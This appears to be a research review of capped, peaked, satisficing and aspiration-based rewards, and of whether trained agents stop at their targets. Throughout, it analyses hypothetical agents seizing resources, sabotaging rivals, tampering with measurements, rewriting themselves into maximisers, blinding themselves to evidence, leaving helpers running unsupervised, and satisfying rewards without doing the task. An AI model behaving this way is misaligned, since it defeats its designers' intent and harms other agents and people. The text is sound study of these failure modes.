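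In the harvest example, a bounded reward greatly raises the chance of success a risky plan needs to be better than a safe one. Suppose an agent can try to seize a whole field of 1,200 units and gets nothing if it fails. With an uncapped reward and a safe plan worth 14 units, the attempt is the better choice if its chance of success exceeds 14/1,200, or about 1.2%. With the threshold reward, its chance of success must exceed 97.7%, because the safe plan succeeds that often.

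Carlsmith's reply fails when the agent has little to lose. If a system wants one paperclip but cannot make any now, even a slim chance of gaining power later may be its best option. A harvesting agent whose safe plan has only a 20% chance of success would likewise prefer a 30% chance of seizing the field. The reply also fails when gaining power takes almost no effort or risk, just as most people would cross the street for a billion-dollar cheque. A saturating reward is therefore most effective for agents that can reach their targets by ordinary means and would have to give something up or take risks to gain more power.

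Predictions about power-seeking are also limited because, as Tarsney proves, one cannot always tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its goals. For example, a full storehouse and a detailed map of the region help with different plans. Tarsney finds the idea of power-seeking more useful for predicting the behavior of agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

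### Armstrong's objection to satisficers

If maximising a saturating reward is unreliable, a designer might instead build a satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan with a high enough expected result. Armstrong objects that a satisficer may turn itself into a maximiser. In Armstrong's example, the satisficer's threshold is an expected 9 paperclips, which it reaches once it is 90% sure of having made ten. A maximiser in the same position would achieve at least as high an expected number. If the satisficer can rewrite its own program, becoming a maximiser may be an easier way to pass the threshold than working out a complicated plan. Armstrong concludes that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers unless their designers rule out every version of this move.

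Under this argument, a satisficer would accept becoming a maximiser but would not necessarily choose to. If an ordinary plan also passes the threshold, the choice depends on which plan the agent considers first or how it breaks ties. Armstrong also excludes the special case in which others penalise an agent for being a maximiser, but this case may be common in a shared environment, because an agent that takes everything can provoke retaliation.

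A commenter on Armstrong's post gave an example where the satisficer does have to change. Sally is on a game show and wants an expected 9 paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, she is offered 9, and she gets 10 if she turns those down. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so before the toss she expects 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximiser she would hold out for 10 and expect 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 10 = 9, so she can meet her target only by becoming a maximiser.

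Sally has this problem because she judges each move separately. If she judged whole strategies before the toss, she could plan to refuse the 9 and would not need to rewrite herself. In this game, however, she would then behave exactly like a maximiser.

The problem also disappears if the cap applies to each outcome instead of the average. With a cap at 9, holding out for 10 is worth 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.5, less than the 9 from accepting. The choice between the two caps matters even more for long shots. A 1% chance of 1,000 units gives an expected harvest of 10, which meets an average target of 10. If the reward for each outcome is capped at 10 units, the same gamble is worth only 0.1.

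As Armstrong notes, an agent with a bounded reward of this kind is a maximiser. It has no reason either to become a paperclip maximiser or to avoid becoming one. The same indifference arises when it delegates work. Another commenter warns that a satisficer may build a helper to gather resources and then leave it running unsupervised. In the harvest, agent A could set up an automatic harvester, collect 10 units and walk away. A plateau reward gives A no reason to switch the machine off, but A would have one if its reward were reduced for as long as the machine ran.

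### Costs and peaked rewards

Small penalties thus counter several of these arguments, but they have to be the right size. In the overshoot example, if the agent is penalized 0.03 for every two units it harvests, and not just for the extra ones, it still plans for 14. Above about 0.14 per two units, the penalty for any plan outweighs its reward, so the agent does best to harvest nothing. Penalties also have to cover everything the designer wants to limit. If the agent is penalized for harvesting but not for fencing off the field, it still has no reason to leave the field open to others. A penalty on energy or time use covers more kinds of action than a penalty on harvested units, though an agent may avoid it by getting others to act.

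A peaked reward such as −|x − 10| penalizes excess. In the overshoot example, this removes the reason to aim high, because the agent misses 10 by 1.60 units on average if it plans for 10 and by 2.33 if it plans for 12. But an agent that plans for 10 ends up below 10 in half of all episodes. A designer who considers shortages worse than surpluses should therefore put the peak above the level that counts as enough. With the peak at 14, the agent falls short of 10 in about 2% of episodes.

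An agent with a peaked reward has a reason to get rid of a surplus, even through sabotage, and it may also try to control its surroundings more tightly. Halving the standard deviation of its total from 2 to 1 raises expected reward by 0.80 if the agent aims for the peak. For an agent that has a hard cap at 10 and aims for 14, the same reduction adds less than 0.02. The first agent might therefore put far more effort into keeping others out of its part of the field, or refuse gifts that would disturb its total.

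If the reward depends on a measured total, the agent can also gain by interfering with the measurement. A scale stuck at 10 would give it the highest possible reward however much it harvested. With a hard cap, an agent safely above the target gains nothing from this, but with a peaked reward, every fluctuation gives it a new reason to try. A related problem can affect satisficers. In the discussion of Armstrong's post, one participant considers an agent that must never let its expected utility fall below the threshold again. Once satisfied, such an agent would blind itself or switch itself off so that it could not receive evidence that lowers its expected utility.

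### Aiming for the target on average

Another approach is to have the agent aim for an expected return equal to the target instead of maximising. An agent with a target of 10 units would reject a plan that yields 50 on average, whereas an ordinary satisficer could accept it. Dumas, supervised by Jobst Heitzig, developed learning algorithms that take this approach.

The simplest version, local relative aspiration, sets the level of ambition with a number λ (lambda) between 0 and 1. Let Q(s, a) be the return the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and then continues as usual. At each step, the agent

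1. finds the lowest and highest Q among its available actions;
2. sets its aspiration to lowest Q + λ × (highest Q − lowest Q);
3. takes an action whose Q equals the aspiration, or, if there is none, picks at random between the nearest action above and the nearest below, with probabilities that make the average equal the aspiration.

Suppose three actions have expected returns of 2, 6 and 12. With λ = 0.4, the aspiration is 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 6, so the agent takes the second action. With λ = 0.7, the aspiration is 9, so the agent chooses the second or third action with equal probability. It always takes the action with the highest expected return at λ = 1 and the lowest at λ = 0. The agent learns its Q values with a modified form of Q-learning. Standard Q-learning adjusts each estimate towards the next reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Local relative aspiration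 replaces the value of that best action with the next state's aspiration.

The method fails to control the total reward when early choices affect later ones. In an example from Dumas, the best policy earns 20, but an agent with ambition λ earns 20λ² on average. Such an agent might first decide whether to enter a field and then whether to harvest 20 units or none. With λ = 0.5, it aims for 10 once it is in the field. Before entering, it therefore compares an option worth 10 with one worth 0 and aims for 5, a quarter of the maximum. With ten such decisions in a row, even an agent with λ = 0.9 would collect only about 35% of the maximum. In other environments the total is linear in λ, so a designer cannot tell from λ alone how much the agent will collect. Dumas also warns that an agent with λ below 1 may still come close enough to maximising to exploit flaws in the reward.

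The obvious alternative is to give the agent a target for the whole episode and subtract each reward from it as it arrives. This can also go wrong. In another example by Dumas, an agent with a target of 10 receives 15 by luck in half the episodes and cannot give any of it back. In the other half it receives 1, aims for the remaining 9 and ends with exactly 10. Its average is therefore 12.5, which is above the target.

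Dumas's solution, called aspiration rescaling, passes a relative position from one state to the next instead of an amount. If the aspiration lies 40% of the way between the lowest and highest returns that the agent could expect after its chosen action, the agent aims for the point 40% of the way up the range in whichever state it reaches. Dumas proves that the agent's average return then matches the aspiration, provided that its estimates are accurate. This condition is demanding because rescaling depends on the actual values, whereas ordinary Q-learning only has to rank the actions correctly.

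An agent that averages 10 units can still end some episodes with too few. In the example with the lucky 15 units, the agent would have to end the other episodes with only 5 units to bring its average down to 10.

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, including Heitzig, 2024) extends the idea to several quantities at once. The user specifies a set of acceptable averages, for example ten apples and oranges in total for at most one euro each. Before acting, the agent uses a model of its environment to work out which combinations of averages it can achieve. At every step it shifts and, if necessary, shrinks the set of acceptable results so that they remain achievable. If the model is correct, the final averages are guaranteed to fall within the user's set. The guarantee covers environments with finitely many states, where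 no state can recur within an episode.

Many policies usually meet such a goal, so Dima and colleagues choose among them using additional safety criteria that favour cautious behaviour. These criteria matter because the guarantee covers only averages. In the harvest example, a designer could require that A average between 10 and 12 units and B at least 10. Each act of sabotage reduces B's harvest from 12 to 9, so A could still sabotage B in two thirds of episodes. The guarantee also assumes that A's model predicts B correctly, which is hard to achieve if B is still learning.

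Turner and Tadepalli's theorem also applies to an agent that aims for an exact average return. If the agent picks at random among all plans with an expected return of 10, it uses only expected utilities, so it still tends to favor larger sets of outcomes. A safety criterion that depends on other features of a plan can change this.

### Quantilizers

A quantilizer limits how hard an agent optimises without giving it a target. It starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action without any optimisation, such as how often people would take it. It ranks the actions by expected return and draws at random from the top fraction q of the distribution. With a human base distribution and q = 0.1, it picks from the best tenth of what people might do.

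Quantilizing limits unusual behaviour, because no action can become more than 1/q times as likely as in the base distribution. If people sabotage a neighbour in 0.1% of cases, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does so in at most 1% of cases, however much reward sabotage brings. The limit weakens if the agent makes several decisions and quantilizes each one separately. With q = 0.1, a sequence of two unusual actions can then become 100 times as likely, and a sequence of three 1,000 times.

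Turner and Tadepalli prove that quantilizers tend to favour larger sets of outcomes if the base distribution gives every outcome the same probability. Their result does not cover base distributions modelled on human behaviour, which may already make most ways of seizing power very unlikely.

With an uncapped reward, a quantilizer still favours larger harvests and has no level at which it stops. It can stop under a plateau reward if the people it imitates usually stop. Suppose people who have 10 units stop in 80% of cases and harvest more in the rest. For an agent with 10 units, stopping and harvesting more earn the same reward, so they rank equally. If the agent breaks ties according to the base distribution, which here is how those people behave, it also stops in 80% of cases. If they usually kept harvesting, the agent would too.

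## When several agents each have a target

Plateau rewards remove the reason to compete for a resource only if all the agents can reach their targets at the same time. If agents A and B each need 10 units and the field yields 20, both can reach their targets.

Suppose two agents divide a field's harvest of 16 units, and each receives the hard-capped reward min(x, 10), where x is its share. At least one agent must fall short of 10 units. Whenever neither has more than 10, their rewards add up to 16, and each unit that A takes from B raises A's reward by 1 and lowers B's by 1, just as it would without a cap. Subtracting 8 from each reward makes the game zero-sum over these splits without changing what either agent prefers, so the agents compete as hard as they would without the cap. The cap matters only when one agent has more than 10 units. If A has 12 and B has 4, for example, A can give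 up 2 units without lowering its reward.

Scarcity made the agents in Gathering aggressive, and a cap too high for them to reach would not have changed their incentives. If fighting destroys units, the agents' interests still partly align, because both can do better by agreeing on a split beforehand.

### What a concave curve changes

When the reward curve is strictly concave, each unit adds less reward than the one before, so the total reward depends on how the agents divide the harvest. The table compares four rewards for a harvest of 16 units. The last column shows how A, holding 8 units, responds to an offer to toss a coin with B for all 16.

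| Reward | Total at 8 and 8 | Total at 10 and 6 | A's gain from taking 1 unit at 8 and 8 | Coin toss for all 16 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncapped | 16 | 16 | +1 | indifferent |
| Hard cap at 10 | 16 | 16 | +1 | refuses |
| Smooth curve, τ = 4 | 1.73 | 1.69 | +0.03 | refuses |
| Threshold at 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | accepts |

Under the smooth curve, the total is highest when the agents share equally, because a unit is worth more to the agent that has less. If each agent has 8 units and A takes one from B, A gains 0.030 and B loses 0.038. The equal split is therefore best for a designer who wants a high total and for an agent whose reward is the total. But an agent rewarded only for its own harvest still gains by taking the unit.

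The curve does affect which penalties and risks A will accept. The ninth unit adds only about a seventh as much reward as the first, so a penalty for taking may deter an agent that has 8 units but not one that has none. A also refuses the coin toss under the curve but accepts it under the threshold. The threshold creates a winner-takes-all contest, because only one agent can reach 10 and an equal split is worthless to both.

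### Learning with an aspiration level

Whether the targets are feasible depends on the agents' actions as well as on quantities. *Bayesian Rationality in Satisfaction Games* (2023) defines a game in which each player only tries to meet a constraint. A satisfaction equilibrium is a combination of actions that meets every player's constraint, so the targets are feasible if at least one such equilibrium exists.

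*Quality-Of-Service Provisioning in Decentralized Networks* (2011) applies the idea to radio devices that need a certain connection quality. Each device learns only whether it is satisfied, and once all of them are satisfied, none changes its action again.

Agents can also learn how much to expect. Most aspiration-based rules repeat a few steps:

1. The agent acts and observes its own payoff.
2. If the payoff is at least as high as its aspiration level, it repeats the action. Otherwise it switches.
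3. It moves its aspiration towards the payoff it received: new aspiration = λ × old aspiration + (1 − λ) × payoff.

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the aspiration moves. After a payoff of 0, an aspiration of 2 falls to 1.98 if λ is 0.99, but to 1 if λ is 0.5.

The economists Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998) analysed a rule of this kind for two players with two actions each in *Evolving Aspirations and Cooperation*. In their version, a player's probability of switching depends on how far the payoff falls short of the player's aspiration, and small random shocks occasionally shift the aspirations. They proved that in games including the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players end up cooperating most of the time if aspirations move slowly enough and shocks are rare enough.

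Agents with fixed targets can fail to find an outcome that would satisfy them all. Crandall and Goodrich give an example in which each player has three actions. The row player's payoff comes first.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 0, 3 | 3, 0.5 | 3, 0 |
| **Row 2** | 0.5, 3 | 4, 4 | 1.5, 3 |
| **Row 3** | 3, 1.5 | 3, 1 | 1, 3 |

Suppose both players have a fixed aspiration of 2.5 and pick at random when dissatisfied. The middle cell satisfies both, and they have a one in nine chance of starting there. Every other cell satisfies exactly one player. That player keeps choosing an outer row or column while the other searches, so they never reach the middle cell. If aspirations can fall, the players may escape this cycle, but possibly by accepting less than 2.5.

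### Stimpson and Goodrich's experiments

The computer scientists Stimpson and Goodrich, in *Learning To Cooperate in a Social Dilemma*, extended the rule to more agents and actions. In their game, each of N agents has M units and decides how many to contribute to a group goal, keeping the rest for itself. After rescaling, its payoff is

(mean contribution − k × own contribution) / (M × (1 − k))

where k lies between 1/N and 1. Everyone receives 1 if all contribute everything and 0 if nobody contributes. Contributing less is always better for the individual, so the only Nash equilibrium is for nobody to contribute. With three agents, two units each and k = 0.5, a lone contributor who gives everything receives −1/3, as Stimpson and Goodrich, in *Nash Equilibrium or Nash Bargaining?*, show. A lone free rider receives 4/3.

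They compared three kinds of learner, each playing against others of its own kind:

- **Q-learners** usually settled on contributing nothing and only occasionally on full cooperation, in 200 trials for each group size (2, 3 and 10 agents). Letting them observe the previous round's contributions made no significant difference.
- **Belief-based learners** predict what the others will do and favour the actions that pay best against the prediction. With five agents, the average payoff fell from 0.5 when they chose at random to 0.012 when they optimised strongly.
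- **Satisficing learners** follow the steps above and choose at random among all actions when dissatisfied. Over 500 games, pairs of them usually reached full cooperation or something close to it.

The satisficers succeeded because their aspirations started high and fell slowly. In the two-agent experiments, aspirations began between 1.5 and 2, above the cooperative payoff of 1. At first almost nothing satisfied the agents, so they tried many combinations of actions. An agent that exploited the other might be satisfied briefly, but its dissatisfied partner kept changing actions and soon ended the exploitation. As aspirations fell, full cooperation was usually the first outcome to satisfy both agents.

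The advantage shrank in larger groups. With ten agents and a moderate number of actions, the average payoff approached 0.5, the same as random choice. Slower learning can help, and Stimpson and Goodrich report a proof that cooperation becomes likely for a suitable λ if all agents start with high and similar aspirations. But the designer must then know roughly how large payoffs can be and accept a longer wait.

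The game also has no noise, so the same contributions always produce the same payoffs. If payoffs fluctuated evenly around an aspiration of 1, a cooperating agent would be dissatisfied about half the time and abandon a good action. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* (2025) notes that earlier work on aspiration-based learning had not studied noisy payoffs, although many engineering applications have them.

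### Games with threshold goals

An agent that maximises its payoff will change its behaviour for any gain, however small, and this can destroy an arrangement that benefits everyone. Suppose two agents, A and B, play a game in which rewards lose half their value with each step. A can take 2 units now, which ends the game, or let B harvest first. If A lets B harvest, B collects 1 unit per step, starting immediately, until it chooses to hand over the field, and A then collects 12 units. B always gains by harvesting for one more step, so it never hands over the field. A expects this and takes the 2 units, although both agents would do better if B harvested for one step and then handed over.

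If B harvests for two steps, its discounted total is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, and A's is 12/4 = 3. A third step would add only 0.25 to B's total but cut A's to 12/8 = 1.5. If B maximises its total, it never hands over, because each extra step adds to that total. A therefore takes the 2 units immediately, and B gets nothing.

Now suppose B only needs a total of at least 1.5. It reaches this after two steps and gains nothing from the additional 0.25 it would get by staying. There is now an equilibrium in which B hands over the field and both agents do better than before. But B also gains nothing by leaving, so the old outcome remains an equilibrium and cooperation is not guaranteed.

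*Multi-Agent Systems with Quantitative Satisficing Goals* (Rajasekaran, Bansal and Vardi, 2023) studies such games for any number of agents. Each agent cares only whether its discounted total reward meets its threshold, a yes-or-no question that a machine with finitely many states can answer by reading the sequence of rewards. The paper uses these machines to find equilibria in deterministic strategies, and proves that the memory required is at most polynomial in the size of the game. The method requires each step to divide the value of rewards by a whole number, such as 2 in the example. For two players, *On Satisficing in Quantitative Games* (Bansal, Chatterjee and Vardi, 2021) had already found that this approach is faster than computing an optimum.

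A single threshold gives no credit for partial success, so Rajasekaran and colleagues also let each agent have several thresholds and try to meet as many as possible. If this game has an equilibrium and the thresholds are close enough together, the original game has an ε-equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than a small amount ε by deviating. Whether the reverse holds is an open question.

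Thresholds remove only some of the deviations made for small gains. An agent with 9.99 units and a target of 10 will deviate for another 0.01, and adding thresholds creates more points at which this can happen. The results also don't show whether learning agents would reach the good equilibria, because they cover only which equilibria exist and how to compute them.

### Who sets the target

A designer who sets all the targets can check that they can all be met at once. If the field yields 16 units, lowering the two agents' targets from 10 to 8 each removes the reason to fight, but there is still a shortage if each agent needs 10.

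Separate owners may have reason to exaggerate their agents' targets. Suppose a mediator divides the 16 units in proportion to the targets the owners declare. If both declare 10, each agent gets 8. If A's owner declares 30 instead, A gets 12 and B gets 4.

An agent whose aspiration adjusts through experience can also gain by being stubborn. Napel (2002) simulated two satisficers that repeatedly play a simplified ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other accepts or rejects it. The players reach efficient outcomes in the long run, but the rule does not steer them towards any particular division. Players that lowered their aspirations slowly and were slow to change their actions got more on average. An owner who can choose how fast an agent's aspiration falls therefore has a reason to make it fall slowly.

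An agent's target can also depend on how other agents perform. Dixon (2000), in *Keeping up with the Joneses*, models an economy with many markets, each shared by two firms. A firm keeps its strategy if it earns at least the average profit in the economy and otherwise experiments. In one version, two cooperating firms earn 2 each, two competing firms earn 1 each, and a lone defector earns, for example, 3 while its victim earns 0. The average can never exceed 2, so firms in a cooperating pair always keep their strategy. Dixon proves that nearly all markets end up cooperating if some do at any point. Cooperation here means collusion, which benefits the firms but usually not their customers.

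As Dixon notes, this result fails if firms aspire to the highest profit that any firm has earned. That profit is 3, which two firms in the same market cannot both earn, so even cooperating firms keep experimenting. The result also depends on lasting partnerships. *Endogenous Selection of Aspiring and Rational rules in Coordination Games* (Dziubiński and Roy, 2007) summarises a related model by Palomino and Vega-Redondo in which players meet new partners at random and only some of them cooperate in the long run.

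A target based on other agents' results can bring back the incentive to harm them, because the reward still contains a relative-performance term even though it flattens at the target. Dixon's firms cannot noticeably change the average of a whole economy, but an agent in a small group can change the group's average. In the harvest example, suppose A is satisfied when it has at least as much as B. If B has sabotaged A, A can reach its target by sabotaging B in return, which leaves both short of the 10 units that each needs. If everyone's target is the best agent's result, harming that agent makes all the others' targets easier to reach.

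Even an agent that bases its target only on its own past harvests can lose the benefit of saturation. Suppose A has a target of 10, harvests 12 units each round and updates its target with λ = 0.9. After ten rounds its target is 11.3, and a harvest of 11 no longer satisfies it. An average of past harvests cannot exceed the best of them. A target equal to the best harvest is worse, because one lucky round raises it permanently. If a field normally yields 24 units and each of two agents has once harvested 16, their targets add up to 32, so a normal yield cannot meet both.

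Designers may still want high aspirations because dissatisfaction encourages exploration. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, trained single agents whose reward depended partly on how far each payoff exceeded an aspiration level and the agent's own expectations. These agents learned faster in many environments than agents with the ordinary reward, but did worse when aspirations were too high. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, found that a satisficing learner never stops exploring if its target is out of reach, and that adjusting the target based on evidence reduces its losses. In a shared environment, an agent that never stops exploring can also keep disrupting arrangements that would satisfy the others.

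Aspirations can also be too high in simulations of players on a grid. In *Win-Stay-Lose-Learn Promotes Cooperation in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, dissatisfied players try to copy a neighbour's strategy. Intermediate aspirations can lead to almost complete cooperation, while very high ones make the game behave much as it would without satisficing. In *Dynamic aspiration based on Win-Stay-Lose-Learn rule in spatial prisoner's dilemma game*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2021) let aspirations respond to payoffs and found that the outcome depended on their starting levels.

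### A maximiser among satisficers

When resources are plentiful, satisficers lose little by sharing them with a maximiser. Suppose 100 agents share 1,200 units. If 99 of them stop at their target of 10 units, they leave 210 for a single maximiser, and everyone has enough. But if the designer then copies the agents with the largest harvests, maximisers can spread until their demands exceed the supply. Selecting agents by whether they met their targets would avoid this.

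Selection on performance doesn't always favour maximisers. Dziubiński and Roy modelled a population whose members meet at random and do best if both choose the better of two options. Maximisers give up a small part of their payoff to find out what others are doing, while satisficers share a fixed aspiration, and players tend to adopt whichever rule has recently had the higher payoff. If the aspiration is low, the maximisers always die out. If it is high, either they die out and everyone chooses the better option, or both kinds survive and the maximisers keep choosing the worse one. The result depends on how much payoff maximisers give up for information. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they need no information to see that defecting gives the higher payoff, so Dziubiński and Roy expect them to survive there.

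A satisficer can also learn to protect itself from agents that never cooperate. If nobody else contributes in Stimpson and Goodrich's game, the satisficer does best by contributing nothing, for a payoff of 0. Its aspiration falls with each bad payoff, and for a while after it drops below 0, contributing nothing is the only satisfying action. If the agent tries that action during this period, it keeps doing it. Otherwise, its aspiration may fall until it is satisfied with contributing alone. With eleven possible contributions (0 to 10), their formula gives a probability of at least about 60% that the agent settles on contributing nothing at λ = 0.99, and over 99.9% at λ = 0.999, though learning then takes about ten times as long.

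An opponent that adapts is more dangerous. Crandall and Goodrich describe how it can "pump" a satisficer by allowing it high payoffs until its aspiration rises. The safe action then no longer satisfies it, so it tries a risky one, which the opponent punishes. In one zero-sum game, the safe action guarantees the satisficer at least 2, while the risky one can lead to a loss of 9. The opponent in that game knew the satisficer's aspiration and next action. In another game, a payoff-maximising learner called WoLF-PHC learned to exploit a satisficer without this information at λ = 0.99, but at λ = 0.999 the satisficer earned more than its guaranteed amount.

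Crandall and Goodrich's later algorithm, SALT, occasionally shifts its aspiration to levels associated with high payoffs in its past play. They prove that in any repeated matrix game, whatever the other agents do, its long-run average payoff is, with high probability, close to the best that a single action can guarantee. In most games, it also reaches efficient outcomes against copies of itself, regardless of its initial aspiration.

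A maximiser might be expected to benefit from a partner that is easy to satisfy. *Satisfaction and Regret in Stackelberg Games* (2024) examines games in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds. It conjectures that the leader does at least as well if the follower only wants to reach a threshold. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, prove this for games where the leader's best commitment is a single action, but show that it can fail when the leader does best by randomising. The following numbers fit their counterexample, with the leader's payoff first:

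| | Follower plays safe | Follower takes a risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays top** | 0, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Leader plays bottom** | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the leader plays each row half the time, a maximising follower expects a payoff of 1 from either choice. If the leader plays bottom slightly more often, the follower takes the risk and the leader earns almost 3. A follower that only wants at least 1 prefers the safe choice because it always succeeds, so the chance of a higher payoff doesn't tempt it. The leader's best option is then to play bottom every time, which earns 2 if the follower happens to take the risk and 1 if it does not.

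A maximiser can also steer satisficers towards cooperation. *Learning Nudges for Conditional Cooperation* (Kulkarni and Brunswicker, 2024) grouped three aspiration-based learners with one agent trained by deep reinforcement learning. In each of 25 rounds, every player received a token and chose how much of it to put into a pool, which the game multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. The trained agent's reward was either the total that the other three contributed or the share of them that gave more than half a token. Total contributions were 8.2% higher with the first reward and 8.9% higher with the second than in groups of four aspiration-based learners, over 10,000 test games each.

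The trained agent in this experiment maximised the others' contributions, not its own payoff. A selfish maximiser gets back only 0.4 of each token it contributes, so it would contribute only if this led the others to give enough in later rounds to make up the loss. Kulkarni and Brunswicker did not test such an agent, but their result suggests that aspiration-based learners respond to what a maximiser does, and a selfish maximiser might learn to exploit this.

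## Whether trained agents stop at the target

An agent does not always learn the behaviour that its reward favours. Suppose a designer caps a harvesting agent's reward at 10 units and finds that the agent collects an average of 10 units per episode. The agent may have learned to stop at 10, but it may also be unable to collect more, or it may collect nothing in half of its episodes and 20 units in the rest.

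### What would count as stopping

At least four things can happen when an agent trains with a target, and each leaves different traces in the data.

| What the agent does | What the data show |
|---|---|
| Stops | It reaches the target reliably and then takes little more |
| Continues past the target | It reaches the target reliably and keeps harvesting |
| Never learns the task | It scores about as well as an agent that acts at random |
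| Satisfies the signal without doing the task | It collects most of the available reward but does little of the work |

To tell these apart, a designer can first train the same kind of agent without a cap. If that agent collects 30 units, this kind of agent can overshoot, so a harvest of 10 under the cap is a sign that the capped agent stops at the target. The designer can also move the target to 8 or 12 units and check whether the harvest changes to match. Recording shortages and surpluses separately helps, because a single score can hide which occurred.

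An agent may sensibly harvest slightly more than the target as a safety margin. It has failed to stop only if it keeps taking units once it has that margin.

### Gridworlds with too much and too little

Pihlakas (2025), in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, built small test environments in which agents move around a 5-by-5 grid. One, Food Unbounded, simply rewards eating. In another, Homeostasis, eating still earns a reward, but the agent loses reward whenever its stored food is below a lower threshold or above an upper one.

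Pihlakas tested three standard learning algorithms (DQN, PPO and A2C), each with three network designs, and ran 100 trials of each combination. In each trial, an agent trained from scratch for about a million steps and then played 100 test episodes of 400 steps. A random agent and one that follows hand-written rules provide rough lower and upper bounds. Pihlakas also tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model from 2024, in a single trial. The table gives average scores when the field's layout changed between episodes, with ranges across the three network designs.

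| Agent | Food Unbounded | Homeostasis | Food Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.85 | −90.75 | −87.45 |
| DQN | 19.86 to 19.88 | −91.56 to −90.68 | −87.34 to −81.79 |
| PPO | 4.47 to 9.46 | −92.35 to −92.28 | −90.08 to −88.87 |
| A2C | 0.50 to 0.62 | −92.33 to −92.29 | −89.35 to −88.99 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.95 | −92.75 | 11.35 |
| Hand-written rules | 19.90 | 8.20 | 41.50 |

DQN nearly matched the hand-written rules when food was good without limit, so it could find food and eat it. In Homeostasis, it did no better than chance. Even without a limit, PPO did much worse than DQN and A2C learned almost nothing, so we can learn little about limits from their Homeostasis scores.

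DQN's scores don't show whether it ate too much, because they combine the reward for eating with the penalties for shortage and excess. An agent that starves and one that overeats can end up with similar totals. GPT-4o-mini and some A2C agents probably failed by avoiding food. GPT-4o-mini scored −92.75 in Homeostasis and exactly twice that, −185.50, in a version with separate needs for food and drink. When the layout stayed fixed, two of the three A2C designs also scored −92.75 in Homeostasis, and all three scored −185.50 with both needs. An agent that never eats or drinks would get the same score every time, whereas overeating would rarely produce such exact agreement because the total would depend on when the agent found the food. However, A2C had learned to eat in the same fixed layouts when there was no limit.

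With a fixed layout, DQN's Homeostasis score improved to −72.91 for the simplest network, still far below the hand-written rules' score of +8.20. Failed learning therefore explains the results at least as well as greed does. The results also don't show how an agent behaves on a reward plateau, because these rewards are not flat at the target. Eating still earns reward there, and the agent has to weigh that reward against a penalty.

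Incompetence can easily look like restraint in another of Pihlakas's environments, where food grows back more slowly when little is left. The random agent scored 9.04, against 0.64 for the hand-written rules. The random agent took a while to find its first meal, and in the meantime food spread across the map.

In Food Sharing, two agents share one food tile that never runs out, but only one can eat at a time. Each agent is rewarded for eating and penalized for hunger and for moving. It also earns a cooperation reward whenever the other agent eats, which is the opposite of a relative-performance term. Overeating is not penalized. An agent that steps aside therefore does so because it is rewarded when the other eats, so the environment cannot be used to test whether agents make room for others once they have had enough.

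With changing layouts, the trained agents again scored close to the random one. With a fixed layout, DQN scored between −37.65 and −5.50. PPO with the simplest network scored −3.64 when the two agents learned separately and −43.88 when they shared one network. The hand-written rules scored 48.50. GPT-4o-mini was the only learner with a positive score, 11.35, but that comes from one practice episode and one test episode. Averages over many trials can also mislead, since Pihlakas saw DQN agents perform notably well in 95% of trials and fail badly in the other 5%.

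### An agent that can reset its own needs

An agent can also collect a bounded reward without doing what the designer wanted. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) used PPO to train single agents on DoorKey, a task in which the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Reaching the goal earned a reward of at most 1, which shrank the longer the agent took. The agent also had three needs, which it could relieve by seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors.

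Each need started at 0.5 and grew with every step. The drive was the sum of the squared needs, so it started at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. The agent's homeostatic reward was the reduction in drive. By the telescoping argument, this reward could not total more than 0.75 in an episode. In some runs, Metoyer gave the agent an extra action that reset all three needs to zero.

With the reset, the number of training runs that learned to solve the task fell from 71 of 80 to 2 of 80. In KeyCorridor, a second task with a key and a locked door, it fell from 20 of 20 to none.

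The reward did not favour this outcome. An agent that never reaches the goal earns at most 0.75. On each of 200 sampled layouts, with the reset available, Metoyer found a solution that earned at least 1.46. In the best of these solutions, the agent pressed reset once or twice and then went to the goal.

Most of the trained agents did not abandon the task for the reset, because they had never learned the task. In replays, their needs stayed low and they collected 93% to 96% of the maximum relief. In DoorKey they picked up the key in 73% to 92% of episodes but opened the door in only 14% to 17%, and they still chose among their seven actions almost at random. All but one of the 80 runs reached the goal by chance at some point in training. Of the 77 that did so and later failed, only 7 had partly learned to reach it.

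Metoyer offers an explanation but did not test it. An agent that acts at random presses reset about once every seven steps, which is enough to keep its needs low. The frequent small rewards for relieving those needs may then obscure the rare reward for reaching the goal.

A price on the reset solved the problem. Metoyer tested this in DoorKey with slowly growing needs:

| Cost per press | Runs that solved the task |
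|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 |

Metoyer had predicted that a penalty of 0.1 would be too low and that only 3 of 20 runs would succeed. It may have been enough partly because presses quickly lose their value. The first press relieves a drive of 0.75. Seven steps after a reset, each need has grown to only 7/160, so another press relieves a drive of about 0.006.

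The homeostatic reward was useful when agents could satisfy it only through work. In the same setting, 11 of 20 runs solved DoorKey with the goal reward alone, and all 20 solved it when the homeostatic reward was added without a reset.

When needs grew faster, however, agents without a reset often wasted time in another way, by repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up again. None did this at the slower growth rates, but 18 of 20 did when needs grew by 1/30 per step. The behavior did not benefit them, because it relieved one need while the other two stayed high. It also depended on a setting of the learning algorithm, and in KeyCorridor agents stopped doing it during training.

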